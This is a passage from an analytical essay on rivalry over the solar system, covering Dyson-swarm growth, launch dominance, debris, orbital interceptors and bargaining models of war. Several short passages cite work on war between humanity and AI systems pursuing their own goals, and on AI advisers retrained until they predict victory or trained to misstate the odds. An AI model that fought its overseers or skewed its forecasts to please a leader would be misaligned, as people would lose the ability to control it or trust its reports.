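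The 31-year estimate is a rough guide at best. Armstrong and Sandberg left out the energy needed to refine the material and the infrastructure needed to handle it. Heat might also limit how fast anyone could dismantle a planet. But the five years they allow for building a thin sheet of solar cells is a long time if robots far better than today's do the work.

### What a head start is worth

If two rivals grow at the same rate from the same starting size, the leader's advantage is:

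ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

Suppose A starts six months before B, and both keep growing until they have used up all the material. If swarms double every year, A's swarm will be 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times the size of B's, and A will end up with 59% of the material. If swarms double every month, A's will be 2^6, or 64, times the size of B's, and A will end up with more than 98%. The first result is close to the race that both sides preferred to war, and the second is close to the one that would make B fight. Neither side can tell which result to expect without knowing the doubling time.

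A rival that starts later can make up for the delay by starting with more equipment. Having ten times as much equipment is equivalent to a lead of 3.3 doublings, which is about 3.3 years of growth if equipment doubles every year, or 3.3 months if it doubles every month. A small country or a company could therefore beat a much larger power by starting early enough, but the head start it needs depends on how fast machines can copy themselves.

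Jordan Stone, who researches space governance at Imperial College London, makes the strongest claims for such a head start. He divides the competition for humanity's future into three stages: control of Earth, then the Sun's energy, then the galaxy. If nobody wins control of Earth, he thinks whoever starts a Dyson swarm first could well win the Sun's energy. In his version of the Armstrong and Sandberg model, the first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years. If the first mover had spent $500 million to get started, a rival who noticed four years later would need to spend $40 billion to catch up, and might not be able to build and launch that much equipment at any price.

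Stone adds that the rival might well be slow to notice. The first mover could claim to be mining asteroids, which would need collectors anyway, or it could work on the far side of the Sun, where telescopes on Earth couldn't see it. He gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and doesn't expect it to work for long. Collectors closer to the Sun could also shade a rival's, making sunlight harder to share.

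Critics have replied that a gap of several years is unlikely. A country that can build a self-copying industry in space can also build one on Earth, and no rival with the technology would sit idle for a year, knowing it would fall behind as others doubled their industry. This reply is strongest for rivals who reach the technology at the same time and choose freely when to begin. It is weaker if one country has cheap rockets and the others don't, or if a government uses its first robots for defence at home.

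Another reply, close to Davidson's argument, is that growth on Earth may settle the contest before space matters much. If industry doubled every month, a six-month lead would make one power's industry 64 times the size of its rival's before it reached the planet's limits. The race to build a swarm would then probably not change the winner. But a power that moved into space early might overtake a larger economy still limited by waste heat on Earth.

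The build times are the weakest part of Stone's case. He expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years to build, based on his own unpublished changes to the 2013 model, and he calls the range a subjective opinion. A first mover would also have to invent most of the equipment, from refineries that work without gravity to factories that copy themselves. The research effort would be larger than the Apollo programme, and so hard to hide.

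The term "first mover" is vague. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a study for the research organisation RAND, warn that military planners often assume an advantage in moving first without saying what the move is. Landing the first mining robot on an asteroid, starting the first self-copying factory and firing the first shot are all first moves, but the growth formula applies only to starting the factory.

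### Rockets as a bottleneck

Every rival starts on Earth, so one that controlled rocket launches could decide who took part in the race. Forethought's November 2026 podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* covers this possibility and why SpaceX could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its largest rocket, is flying regularly.

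Published targets show how that could happen. SpaceX designed Starship to be fully reusable, and it should carry 100 to 150 tonnes to low orbit. A discussion in Fair Observer's *FO Exclusive* envisages 300 to 1,000 or more Starship flights a year from about 2029. It expects 15 to 20 flights a year for China's Long March 5, which carries 25 tonnes. At those rates, Starship would lift at least 30,000 tonnes a year and Long March 5 at most 500.

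These are ambitions, however, and the comparison leaves out China's newer rockets. Starship reached orbit and released 26 satellites in September 2026, but SpaceX has yet to show that it can routinely recover and reuse both stages. China recovered an orbital-class booster for the first time that summer, and the Chinese company LandSpace recovered one a few weeks later, according to *HTK* (2026), a webcast by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The American lead in reusable rockets might last years, but probably not decades.

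Whoever led in launches could take the most useful orbits and the best sites on the Moon without threatening anyone. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, call this soft lock-out and estimate that it would add $49–73 billion to a rival's cost of establishing a comparable presence in space, or about 5–7% of a $1 trillion project. That is too little to deter any government that wanted a share of the Sun.

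### Could debris close the sky?

A leader could try to block rivals' launches by filling the orbits around Earth with debris after its own equipment had left. Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) examines the idea. A rocket's expected number of fatal collisions is the rate at which dangerous debris crosses each square metre, multiplied by the rocket's area and the time it spends in the crowded region. Moorhouse puts the rate today at about 10⁻¹¹ per square metre per second. A rocket with an area of 100 square metres takes about 500 seconds to get through, so the expected number of collisions is 5×10⁻⁷, or one loss in every two million launches. Satellites face a far higher risk because they stay in orbit for years.

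He then considers a severe case of Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which collisions create debris that causes more collisions. Even if it made space 500,000 times more dangerous, a rocket would face an average of 0.25 fatal collisions and get through about 78% of the time. Each successful launch would cost about 28% more, which would hardly stop anyone from leaving Earth, though the danger to satellites would be much greater.

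Debris spread on purpose could be worse, because it could consist entirely of fragments about a millimetre across, which would be very numerous. Moorhouse calculates that each kilogram of such fragments would add about 1.7×10⁻⁷ expected collisions per launch, and assumes that every hit destroys the rocket. On that basis, 10,000 tonnes would cause an average of 1.7 collisions per launch and leave only 18% of rockets intact. Starship could carry that much in 70 to 100 flights.

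The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since many hits by debris this size would not destroy a rocket, and shielding would stop many others. The debris would also spread around the whole planet and endanger the attacker's own rockets. Air resistance would bring the finest particles down within months or days, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them, and everyone would see it launching thousands of tonnes. Stone, Moorhouse and their colleagues describe the strategy as ineffective. It might still tempt an actor whose industry in space no longer needed anything from Earth, since its own rockets would no longer need to get through.

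### Interceptors in orbit

Shooting down rockets would be more selective. As Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* explains, satellites would detect a launch and pass the rocket's path to an interceptor, which would fly into the rocket. The US wants such weapons for Golden Dome, a planned shield against missiles, but no constellation of them exists. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, traces the idea in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) to an Air Force programme of 1961. It considers Golden Dome more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles, which grew out of President Reagan's missile defence programme.

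Stone and colleagues estimate that a system to attempt hard lock-out, their term for keeping rivals out of space by force, would cost $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, should cost about $1.2 trillion over the same period, so the US could afford a lock-out system. They believe nobody had priced such a lock-out before. Their estimate covers only today's fixed launch sites, but a rival could build others or launch from ships.

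The orbits make such a system expensive. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out in Aviation Week that interceptors in low orbit circle the planet, so only a few are within reach of a given launch site at any moment. If each were in range 1% of the time, the US would need 1,000 in orbit to keep ten ready. A rival that launched twenty rockets together would then get at least ten through, and the US would have to buy another 1,000 interceptors to stop those ten.

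Missile defence also has a discouraging record. The US has spent more than $500 billion on it over about 70 years, and according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, no system has been shown able to stop even one missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. This evidence applies only partly to lock-out, because a missile shield has to cope with decoys and surprise attacks, and a single failure could destroy a city. Cargo rockets are large, take off from known places and carry no warheads, so a blockade could let a few through without disaster.

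But a few loads getting past the blockade might be enough. If one load of 100 tonnes could grow into a self-copying factory, it would reach about a million tonnes after 13 doublings, a little over a year at one doubling a month. The blockade would also have to last for years while the leader built up its industry, whereas a missile shield has to work for an hour. Rivals could use the time to launch rockets faster than the interceptors could stop them, or to attack the interceptors with anti-satellite missiles, lasers, jamming and hacking. They could also threaten war on Earth.

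Nuclear weapons make that threat more likely. An interceptor that can destroy a cargo rocket soon after launch could probably destroy a nuclear missile too, so a rival would see the blockade as an attempt to disarm it. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues that even a shield that doesn't work raises the risk of nuclear war. Russia and China would build more warheads, as well as weapons to attack the system, in case it improved later. Interceptors that have to hit a missile within minutes of launch would also leave people little time to correct mistakes in a crisis.

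Parrack expects the US to build the capability and then hold back from using it. The capability would still affect a negotiation, because a rival unsure of American restraint would settle for less. Stone and colleagues give lock-out about a 5% chance of producing a decisive strategic advantage. They give 85% to a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still recover from, and 10% to power in space reflecting power on Earth. These judgements have no track record behind them, but they suggest that a race is the most likely alternative to a deal.

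### Whether attack beats defence in space

The stability of a race would depend on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each unit spent on defence. The usual view is that space favours the attacker, because satellites follow predictable paths, have no cover and have usually cost much more than the missiles that can destroy them. China demonstrated this vulnerability in 2007 when it shot down one of its own weather satellites. According to Outpost Studios' *Why Space Wars Are Coming*, the US has since publicly acknowledged for the first time that it has put weapons in orbit.

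RAND's *Why the United States Should Not Fear a Space Pearl Harbor* (2025) argues that this view is too pessimistic. Much of the fear dates from a time when the US relied on a handful of very expensive satellites. RAND doesn't deny that China could do serious damage, but it argues that a quick attack could not realistically leave American forces helpless, because newer satellite systems are more resilient and there are backups on the ground.

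The size of a satellite constellation affects how an attacker would try to disable it. In Defense Daily's *SPACECOM Officials See Use For, And Threat From, Space Fires*, Lieutenant General Rick Zellmann of US Space Command doubts that anyone would fire 10,000 missiles at 10,000 satellites. He worries more about hacking and lasers, which can disable many satellites cheaply, and about cheap drones that could destroy the few ground stations through which all the satellites send their data. Adding more satellites would not protect a constellation against the loss of those stations.

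A young Dyson swarm would probably be most vulnerable at its mines, refineries and factories. Its collectors would be numerous and cheap, but it would have few of these facilities, and destroying them would stop the swarm from growing. Before a swarm exists, most of the targets are on Earth, where the military balance depends on missiles, cyberattacks and nuclear deterrence. A first factory on Mercury might be safer than a launch pad on Earth, because a weapon from Earth would normally take months to arrive and the defenders could see it coming.

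The owner of a large swarm could use its energy as a weapon. One millionth of the output of a swarm a thousandth of full size would be more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the owner could focus even a small part of that on a city or a launch pad, a rival confined to Earth would have little defence. If both rivals owned swarms, each would be aiming at where the other's machines had been some minutes earlier, because light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Earth's orbit to the Sun. But collectors are easy to track and have to be thin, so they might not be able to dodge or survive a beam.

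If a swarm doubles every seven months and an attack destroys 90% of it, the owner needs 3.3 doublings, or about two years, to recover. Meanwhile, a rival whose swarm survived would keep growing at the same rate, so the ratio of its swarm to the owner's would stay ten times higher than before the attack. An attack that does only temporary damage could therefore decide the race permanently, unless the victim could do the same in return.

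Nobody knows whether either side could defend what it claimed in space. No two countries have fought a battle there, and the military studies concern satellites that serve armies on Earth. How well armour, decoys, spare factories and lasers would work across tens of millions of kilometres depends on machines that nobody has designed. If defence turns out to be easier than attack, each side could keep what it reached first, and the race would produce a rough division without a treaty. If attack is easier, holdings on Mercury would be no safer than satellites are now, and a small lead could be enough to take everything.

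## Hidden strength and misjudged odds

In the bargains described so far, both rivals agree on A's chance of winning. Two actors competing for Mercury would have little reason to agree on it, because nobody has ever fought with the weapons and factories that would decide a war. Each would also know far more about its own machines than about the other's.

### How much disagreement a bargain can survive

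Let p be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and let q be B's estimate of A's chance. As before, A refuses any share below p − a, but B now lets A have at most q + b. A deal exists only if p − a is less than q + b. No bargain is possible when:

p − q > a + b

The rivals can therefore disagree about the odds by up to their combined war costs and still find a division that both prefer to fighting. In the earlier example, war costs A 0.10 and B 0.15, for a total of 0.25. If A puts its chance of winning at 70% and B puts A's chance at 55%, A insists on at least 0.60 of the prize and B will concede up to 0.70, so they can settle anywhere in between.

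Now suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 80%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. A insists on at least 0.70, B will concede no more than 0.65, and they fight. If A's true chance was 60%, the war was worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B. A split of 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B would have left both better off, but both would have refused it.

Misjudged odds make a deal harder only when the two sides are overconfident. If A put its chance of winning at 50% and B put A's chance at 70%, both would accept any share for A from 0.40 to 0.85 rather than fight. When the prize is very large, less overconfidence is enough to prevent a deal. The two sides could correct their estimates by comparing what they know, but, as Fearon stressed, each gains by bluffing or concealing information.

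### Gambling that the rival is weak

A war can also start when the two sides' estimates are close enough for a deal. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* describes an actor that makes one offer to a rival, B, without knowing how strong B is. Suppose B would win 60% of the time if strong and 30% if weak. With war costs equal to 15% of the prize, a strong B would accept 45% of the prize and a weak B would accept 15%.

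A can offer 0.45, which B will accept whether it is weak or strong, and keep 0.55. Or it can offer 0.15, which a weak B accepts, leaving A with 0.85, but a strong B refuses, leading to a war worth 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 to A. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is strong, the low offer gives A an average of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.63. That is more than the certain 0.55, so A makes the low offer, and there is war if B is strong.

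In general, A makes the low offer whenever it puts the probability that B is strong below d/(d + a + b), where d is the difference between a strong and a weak B's chance of winning. Here that threshold is 0.30/0.55, or about 55%. If the combined costs of war, a + b, were 0.00025 of the prize, as in the earlier example of a thousandfold larger prize, the threshold would be 99.9%, so A would risk the low offer unless it was almost certain that B was strong.

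This war broke out even though the condition p − q > a + b was not met. A's average estimate of its own chance of winning is 58%, but a strong B knows it is 40%. The gap of 0.18 is smaller than a + b, which is 0.25. Any share for A between 0.48 and 0.55 would therefore have suited both sides, but A passed over those shares because it hoped for more.

B cannot prevent the war by announcing that it is strong. A knows that a weak B would say the same, since being believed would triple its share from 0.15 to 0.45. B could back up its claim by doing something a weak B would not dare to do, such as moving weapons towards A's factories. This works only because it might start a war, and Slantchev and Tarar call it costly signalling.

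An actor sometimes gains more by hiding its strength than by showing it. A jamming system that disables a rival's mining robots is most useful if the rival has no time to redesign them. The system's owner could reveal it, which might win a better deal but would let the rival prepare, or keep it secret for a war that the rival would not have risked had it known about the system.

Slantchev and Tarar were replying to Fey and Ramsay, two political scientists who had claimed that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational actors. In Fey and Ramsay's models, either side can guarantee peace by choosing to negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar object that this lets one side impose terms on a rival that would rather fight, and they are right that states have no such power. But they count a strong B as optimistic simply because it knows its odds are good. In their example, B therefore makes no mistake,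 and even A only takes a reasonable risk that turns out badly.

### What rivals for the solar system could hide

Analysts can estimate a data centre's computing power from its size in satellite photographs and its electricity supply, but they cannot see which algorithms it runs or how capable the developer's internal models are. Spies in a rival's leading AI project could find out, but neither side could count on having them, and a government that caught one could feed its rival false reports through the spy.

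The growth rate of automated industry is also hard to observe. Suppose two powers have robot workforces of equal size, but one doubles every year and the other every six months. After two years, the faster-growing workforce is four times as large. A rival that counted the robots today would see no difference, and a government could hide its growth rate for longer by stockpiling parts before assembling them.

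Space weapons raise a different problem, because neither side has all the information that matters. A might know from tests how much heat its laser delivers at a million kilometres, while only B knows how much heat its collectors can survive, so each would have to guess the other's figure.

Actors can also hide how much they care. A cautious actor, which would settle for 100 of the 10,000 units in Moorhouse's example, gains by pretending to be a linear one, which would insist on about 5,000. If two cautious actors each claimed to be linear and confident and demanded 6,000, they could end up in a war that both dreaded. A state might even train its AI negotiator to show no fear of losing, and the rival could not tell from the AI's conduct whether the state itself was afraid.

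### Why the strength of AI is hard to measure

Such errors may be especially likely where AI decides wars. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, makes this argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* about a conflict between people and AI systems that have their own goals and roughly human-level power. Several of his points apply equally well to two states that both rely on AI.

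Developers measure AI with benchmarks, or standard sets of questions and tasks, but nobody knows how to convert a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war. Developers also train AI systems instead of programming each step of their plans, so they have little insight into how a system will pursue a goal. It may behave predictably in tests and then use a surprising strategy in new conditions, such as the first war in space. Goldstein adds that the fighting might be over data and control of networks, which has little precedent.

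Other points depend on the difference between people and machines. Germ weapons can kill people and leave computers unharmed, which makes a war between people and AI hard to predict, but two states would each have both people and computers to protect. Both states would also have machines that decide in nanoseconds. Goldstein notes that people and AI have never fought, whereas human enemies often know each other from earlier wars. States have such records, but tank battles would be a poor guide to a fight over Mercury. He also expects many people to see AI as a docile tool and assume they would certainly beat it. A state would be less likely to make that mistake about another state.

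Goldstein considers the reply that victory might be equally hard for both sides to predict, so they would still agree on the odds. This reply is stronger for two states than for people and AI. If both states were equally unsure and their estimates had the same average, the bargaining range for risk-neutral actors would be as wide as if they knew the odds exactly. Opaque AI leads to war only when the two sides see different evidence.

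Rivals with advanced AI would probably misjudge their odds in a war, because each could run thousands of simulated battles with its own newest models but none with its rival's. This would not necessarily make either side overconfident, since engineers who work on a weapon also know how often it fails, but leaders may hear more about the successes. Goldstein proposes benchmarks of military ability, war games that include AI, and more research into how AI systems reach their decisions. These would help only if both sides believed the results.

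### What capable agents could show each other

Advanced AI might also make it easier to prove one's strength. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, who works with the Center on Long-Term Risk, asks why highly capable AI systems would ever fight if fighting left all of them worse off. He keeps Fearon's private information and commitment problems as causes and adds failures to coordinate, for example when each actor has committed in advance to demands that the other cannot meet.

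Clifton believes that a fuller version of this list covers every such conflict between agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases, though his argument for this is informal. The fuller list includes stakes that the agents can neither split nor allocate by lottery, and cases in which agents settle into a wasteful pattern of behaviour although a better one is available.

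A failure to coordinate can cause war even when nothing is hidden and both sides agree on the odds. If A has bound itself to accept no less than 0.65 of the prize and B no less than 0.45, their demands exceed the whole prize by 0.10.

Clifton separates these problems from conflicts that at least one side does not see as costly. An actor might be purely spiteful, or might prefer punishing a rival forever to settling for less than it wanted. He thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions would shrink the range of possible deals and make the other problems worse. He warns that AI training might produce such preferences by rewarding agents for beating their opponents instead of for doing well.

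He hopes AI systems could address the problem of hidden information by copying themselves and letting a rival inspect the copies. Economists have an encouraging result here, called unravelling. Suppose that B can prove its strength and that everyone knows it can. A strong B will do so to win a better offer, so if B refuses, A concludes that B is weak. The information comes out without anyone forcing B to reveal it.

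### When proof exposes a weakness

Unravelling fails if showing one's strength also shows a rival where to strike. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of a country with a weak point in one of two places. A rival that doesn't know which place it is won't strike, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong one than it would gain by hitting the right one. But inspectors who came to assess the country's army would also find the weak point.

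In the example of A and B, suppose that a strike on the weak point would take 0.05 of the prize from B. If a strong B let A's inspectors in, A would offer it 0.45 and then strike, leaving it with 0.40. War is worth 0.45 to a strong B, so it keeps the inspectors out. Because A cannot tell whether B is strong, it makes its low offer of 0.15 and war follows, even though B could have proved its strength at any time.

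Conditional disclosure solves this problem. B reveals its information only after A has committed to how it will use it. For example, A might commit to giving B 0.50 if B proves strong and 0.20 if it proves weak, and not to exploit the weak point that B reveals. In either case, B gets 0.05 more than it otherwise would. A gets an average of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68, compared with 0.63 from gambling. If B could show its strength without revealing its weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough.

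In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, a later version of the same work, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) consider actors who each choose a device that can read the others' devices before it acts or reveals anything. If all the devices match an agreed set, they exchange their private information and carry out the agreed plan. If one actor uses a different device, the others tell it nothing and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any achievable outcome can then be stable, provided that each actor expects to do at least as well as it could while the others punished it and withheld their information. Such outcomes include peaceful ones that waste nothing.

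Computer programs could serve as these devices by simulating one another, but two programs that simulate each other could run forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs avoid this by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability, ε, using a shared random signal to do so at the same time. A cheat can exploit this to gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

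The method could also help with hidden resolve. In another of the 2022 paper's examples, two firms bid for a good and both pay their bids, but only the higher bidder gets it. A race for the solar system would be similar if both sides spent heavily and one ended up with nearly everything. Each firm privately values the good at between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium each bids half the square of its value. Firms with values of 0.8 and 0.6 bid 0.32 and 0.18, so together they spend 0.50 on a good worth 0.8 to the winner. With conditional disclosure, the firm that values the good more could take it for a very small payment while the other paid nothing. Each firm would agree to this before learning which one valued the good more.

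DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal that no present institution or AI system meets. An actor that shares its program must still prove that the program controls its behaviour. Sharing the program may also reveal secrets in it, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box that reports only what the agents have agreed to disclose and erases itself if a copy tries to send out more. A neural network's commitments may be encoded in millions of numbers that a separately trained network cannot interpret. Developers could make their systems readable to each other by coordinating early, but rivals in an arms race are the least likely to do so.

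In a contest for the solar system, a sealed box can show what a program would do, but not whether the factories listed in its files exist on Mercury. An algorithm is also easy to steal once seen. If a state showed its rival enough to prove that its AI was better, the rival might learn enough to copy it, and a promise not to use that knowledge would be very hard to check.

Clifton also doubts that the methods would be ready in time. AI systems might be able to start a destructive war before they could inspect one another or design more transparent successors. An actor that took the time to build a readable system might fall behind one that did not. Even much later, a civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that a rival could learn this only by running enormous simulations.

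### Whether better forecasts would bring agreement

Even with excellent AI forecasters, rivals can reach different estimates of the odds when one side has facts the other lacks, because skill can't replace missing information. Forecasters with the same facts and equally good methods should reach similar answers.

Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If B's forecaster ignores the possibility, the two sides' estimates differ by 0.30 and there is no deal. If a better forecaster gives a 20% chance that A has such a weapon, B's estimate of A's chance of winning rises to 56%. The gap falls to 0.24, just below the combined war costs, so a narrow range of deals becomes possible. If the forecaster gives only a 10% chance, the gap is 0.27 and there is again no deal. That 10% forecast could be perfectly calibrated, with one in ten rivals in A's position having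 such a weapon, and B could still end up at war with the one that does.

A could share its forecaster's estimate of 80% with B. If B trusted the figure, it would infer that A knew something and raise its own estimate. But A would like B to believe 80% whether or not the weapon existed, and it could train its forecaster to overstate the odds. The two states might instead build one forecaster together and give it both sides' secrets inside a sealed system, but each would have to trust that the other had not supplied false data. The published estimate could also reveal a secret, because if it rose suddenly after A had entered its files, B would infer that A had something important.

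AI advisers trained by rival states may also disagree when they have the same evidence. Goldstein worries that people and AI systems would analyse data so differently that they would make different predictions. Two AI systems trained on different weapons tests, intelligence files and military histories could disagree for the same reason. A leader who wanted a war could keep retraining an adviser until it predicted victory.

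Rival developers often learn from the same public research and train on much of the same text, so their AI advisers might agree about the odds of winning a war more closely than two general staffs do. Shared estimates matter more for keeping the peace than accurate ones, and the advisers could agree on a wrong answer without causing a war. If both put A's chance of winning at 60% when it was really 40%, B might accept 0.40 of the prize although a war was worth 0.45 to it. B would have made a bad bargain, but neither side would see a reason to fight.

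More openness would usually help the two sides reach a shared estimate, but Clifton warns that small improvements in the ability to disclose information or make commitments could make conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure or commitment would prevent it. For example, if promises became somewhat more believable, actors might commit to threats more often.

Accurate information can also increase the risk of war. Suppose B has assumed that A's chance of winning would stay near 60%, but inspectors then find new models in A's laboratories that will raise it to 95% within two years. The two sides now agree on A's strength, but B has a new reason to attack this year, before A's odds improve.

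## Fast shifts in power and the temptation to strike first

If A is about to grow much stronger, it would like to compensate B for staying at peace, because war would harm A too. But A can provide only part of that compensation now. It has to promise the rest, and by the time it is due, A will be strong enough to refuse.

### How much a rising power can offer

Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when such an offer falls short. To see his argument in numbers, suppose that the prize yields 1 unit of value every year, and that both sides value next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's. All the years together are then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 units today. The winner of a war takes everything, and fighting costs each side 1 unit. B compares two amounts and fights if:

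value of war today > this year's yield + 0.9 × what B can hold from next year on

B has an even chance of winning now, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. Suppose its chance will fall to 10% within a year. War would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so B would get nothing from then on if A bargained as hard as it could. B attacks now because the most A can offer today is this year's whole yield, which makes peace worth only 1 to B.

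If B's chance falls only to 45%, a war next year would be worth 3.5 to B, or 3.15 today. A can cover the gap of 4 − 3.15 = 0.85 out of this year's yield of 1, so the two sides stay at peace.

Powell's general condition allows for a more generous A. Once A is stronger, it cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could win by fighting, but it might settle for exactly that much. In the first case, A could win 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 by fighting next year, which leaves at most 2 for B. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B, which is still less than 4, so even a generous A could not prevent this war. In general, Powell says, bargaining fails when one period's shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace would save.

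The speed of the shift matters more than its size. If B's chance fell from 50% to 10% over ten years, by 4 points a year, A could prevent war throughout by giving B about three-quarters of the yield in the first year and less each year after that. The same loss of power in a single year would lead to war because A would have only one year's yield with which to compensate B.

Some leaders have planned around such deadlines. Powell recounts a meeting in November 1937 at which Hitler told his commanders that Germany's relative military strength would peak in 1943–45, and that he was resolved to settle its demand for territory by then at the latest. He also said he might act sooner if a good opportunity arose, and in 1939 he attacked Poland. Germany's aims were aggressive rather than defensive, but its expected decline still gave Hitler a reason not to wait.

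### A prize that pays later

A contest for the solar system makes the problem worse because almost all of the value lies in the future. Nobody gets anything valuable from Mercury yet, so A has very little to hand over this year.

Suppose the prize yields only 0.01 this year and 1 in every later year. It is then worth 0.01 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.01 today, and war is worth 0.5 × 9.01 − 1 = 3.505 to B. If B's chance of winning falls only to 45%, a war next year is still worth 3.15 today. A needs to make up the difference of 3.505 − 3.15 = 0.355 but has only 0.01 to offer this year, so the small shift that was harmless before now leads to war.

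That result depends on A driving the hardest possible bargain next year. In a war then, the two sides would lose 2 units between them, and B would stay at peace if it expected to receive about a fifth of what avoiding that war would save. Most bargains between near-equals would give it more. The table shows how far B's chance of winning can fall from 50% within a year before B prefers to fight.

| This year's yield | If A later concedes nothing it doesn't have to | If A later concedes as much as it credibly can |
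|---|---|---|
| 1 | to 43% | to 23% |
| 0.01 | to 49% | to 29% |

In both columns, postponing the yield reduces the shift in power that the two sides can tolerate by about five and a half points. That leaves almost no room for a shift if A bargains hard, but B can still tolerate a loss of 21 points if A is generous.

The calculation assumes that A can offer nothing else today, but rivals already own land, companies, computer chips and rockets on Earth. If B valued energy linearly, none of these would be worth much beside a third of a year's output from the Sun. But A could also help B keep up by giving it copies of A's best AI models, a share in A's robot factories or guaranteed places on A's rockets. B's chance of winning would then fall more slowly. The most useful concessions are therefore those that reduce the shift in power, though A may be least willing to make them.

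The calculation also assumes that B's decline is certain, that both sides are risk-neutral and that the war is final. B would have less reason to fight now if it could recover from losing the first war, or if A's lead might fade as rivals copied its technology.

In another version of Powell's model, both sides are very patient and war destroys a fixed fraction d of the prize. B fights if its chance of winning will fall by more than d ÷ (1 − d). B can accept a fall of about 33 percentage points if war would destroy a quarter of the prize, 11 points if it would destroy 10%, and only 1 point if it would destroy 1%. This holds even if B makes all the later offers and keeps the whole gain from peace. For linear actors dividing a star, d could be tiny, so almost any visible shift in power could be enough to make B fight.

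Risk-averse rivals can avoid war despite much larger shifts in power. In Moorhouse's example, the rivals are dividing 10,000 units, and B, which has logarithmic tastes and an even chance of winning, values a war at 100 units. If B's chance later fell to 10%, A could use the threat of war to secure only about 3,980 units, which leaves plenty for B. Promising B 100 units, or 1% of the total, would be enough to prevent war now. But after the shift, B could force A to give it only about 2.5 units, because a war would be worth no more than that to B. So even a very cautious B has to believe that A will give it 40 times more than A has to.

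### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

The wars described so far are preventive, and B fights them whether or not A plans to attack. A side attacks pre-emptively when it fears that the other is about to strike and that whoever strikes first will have the advantage.

In the earlier example, A has a 60% chance of winning, and war would cost A 0.10 of the prize and B 0.15. If striking first adds 10 percentage points to either side's chance of winning, A wins 70% of the time when it attacks, so it won't accept less than 0.60. B wins 50% of the time when it attacks, so war is worth 0.35 to B, which will let A have up to 0.65. Deals between 0.60 and 0.65 are still possible. If striking first adds 15 points, A won't accept less than 0.65 and B won't concede more than 0.60. No division can satisfy both, although their combined costs of war haven't changed. In general, no deal is possible when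 twice the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

Both sides would still be better off if they divided the prize and neither attacked, but Powell argues that they can't rely on each other to hold back. A side that keeps negotiating gives up its chance to strike first and passes that chance to its rival, so negotiating shifts power. He therefore traces preventive and pre-emptive wars to the same cause, a shift in power too large for the side it favours to compensate the other.

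The two dangers have different remedies, however. B can make a surprise attack less rewarding by hiding, moving or hardening its weapons, but that helps little if B's worry is that A's factories double every year. In space the two dangers could easily combine, since a successful first strike on a young swarm could decide the race. A side that expects its rival to start a preventive war also has a reason to strike first.

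Powell also describes how the expense of keeping large forces to deter each other can lead rivals to war without any shift in power. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting the war at the best moment. In Powell's model, if both sides are very patient and attacking brings no advantage of its own, at least one prefers war once their combined yearly spending on arms takes a larger share of resources than war would destroy. If each had to spend 6% of its output on guarding its collectors forever, a war that destroyed 10% would look cheaper.

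Eisenhower didn't start that war, although he expected the Soviet Union to acquire a large nuclear force. The United States had a clear lead and could see it shrinking, and Powell's argument predicts the most temptation to strike in that situation. One such case can't refute the argument, since the expected damage from war was enormous, but it shows that a shrinking lead is not enough by itself to cause a war.

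### Attacking on suspicion

In these examples, power shifts because one side grows faster, without either side deciding that it should. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have pointed out that most large, rapid shifts come from a decision to arm, such as starting a nuclear weapons programme. If rivals can see the decision, they can threaten to attack, and the threat usually prevents the arming. War becomes likely when a state might be able to finish arming in secret. A worried rival may then attack without proof, sometimes against a state that isn't arming. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

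With the earlier numbers, B may attack on little suspicion. Suppose that if A doesn't arm, the sides split the prize evenly and peace is worth 5 to B. If A arms in secret, B gets 0.5 this year and nothing afterwards. War is worth 4 to B either way, so B does better by attacking if it thinks the chance that A is arming is above 22%. If B attacked every rival it suspected to exactly that degree, more than three in four of them would not have been arming. If each side lost only 0.5 by fighting instead of 1, B would attack at a suspicion of about 12%.

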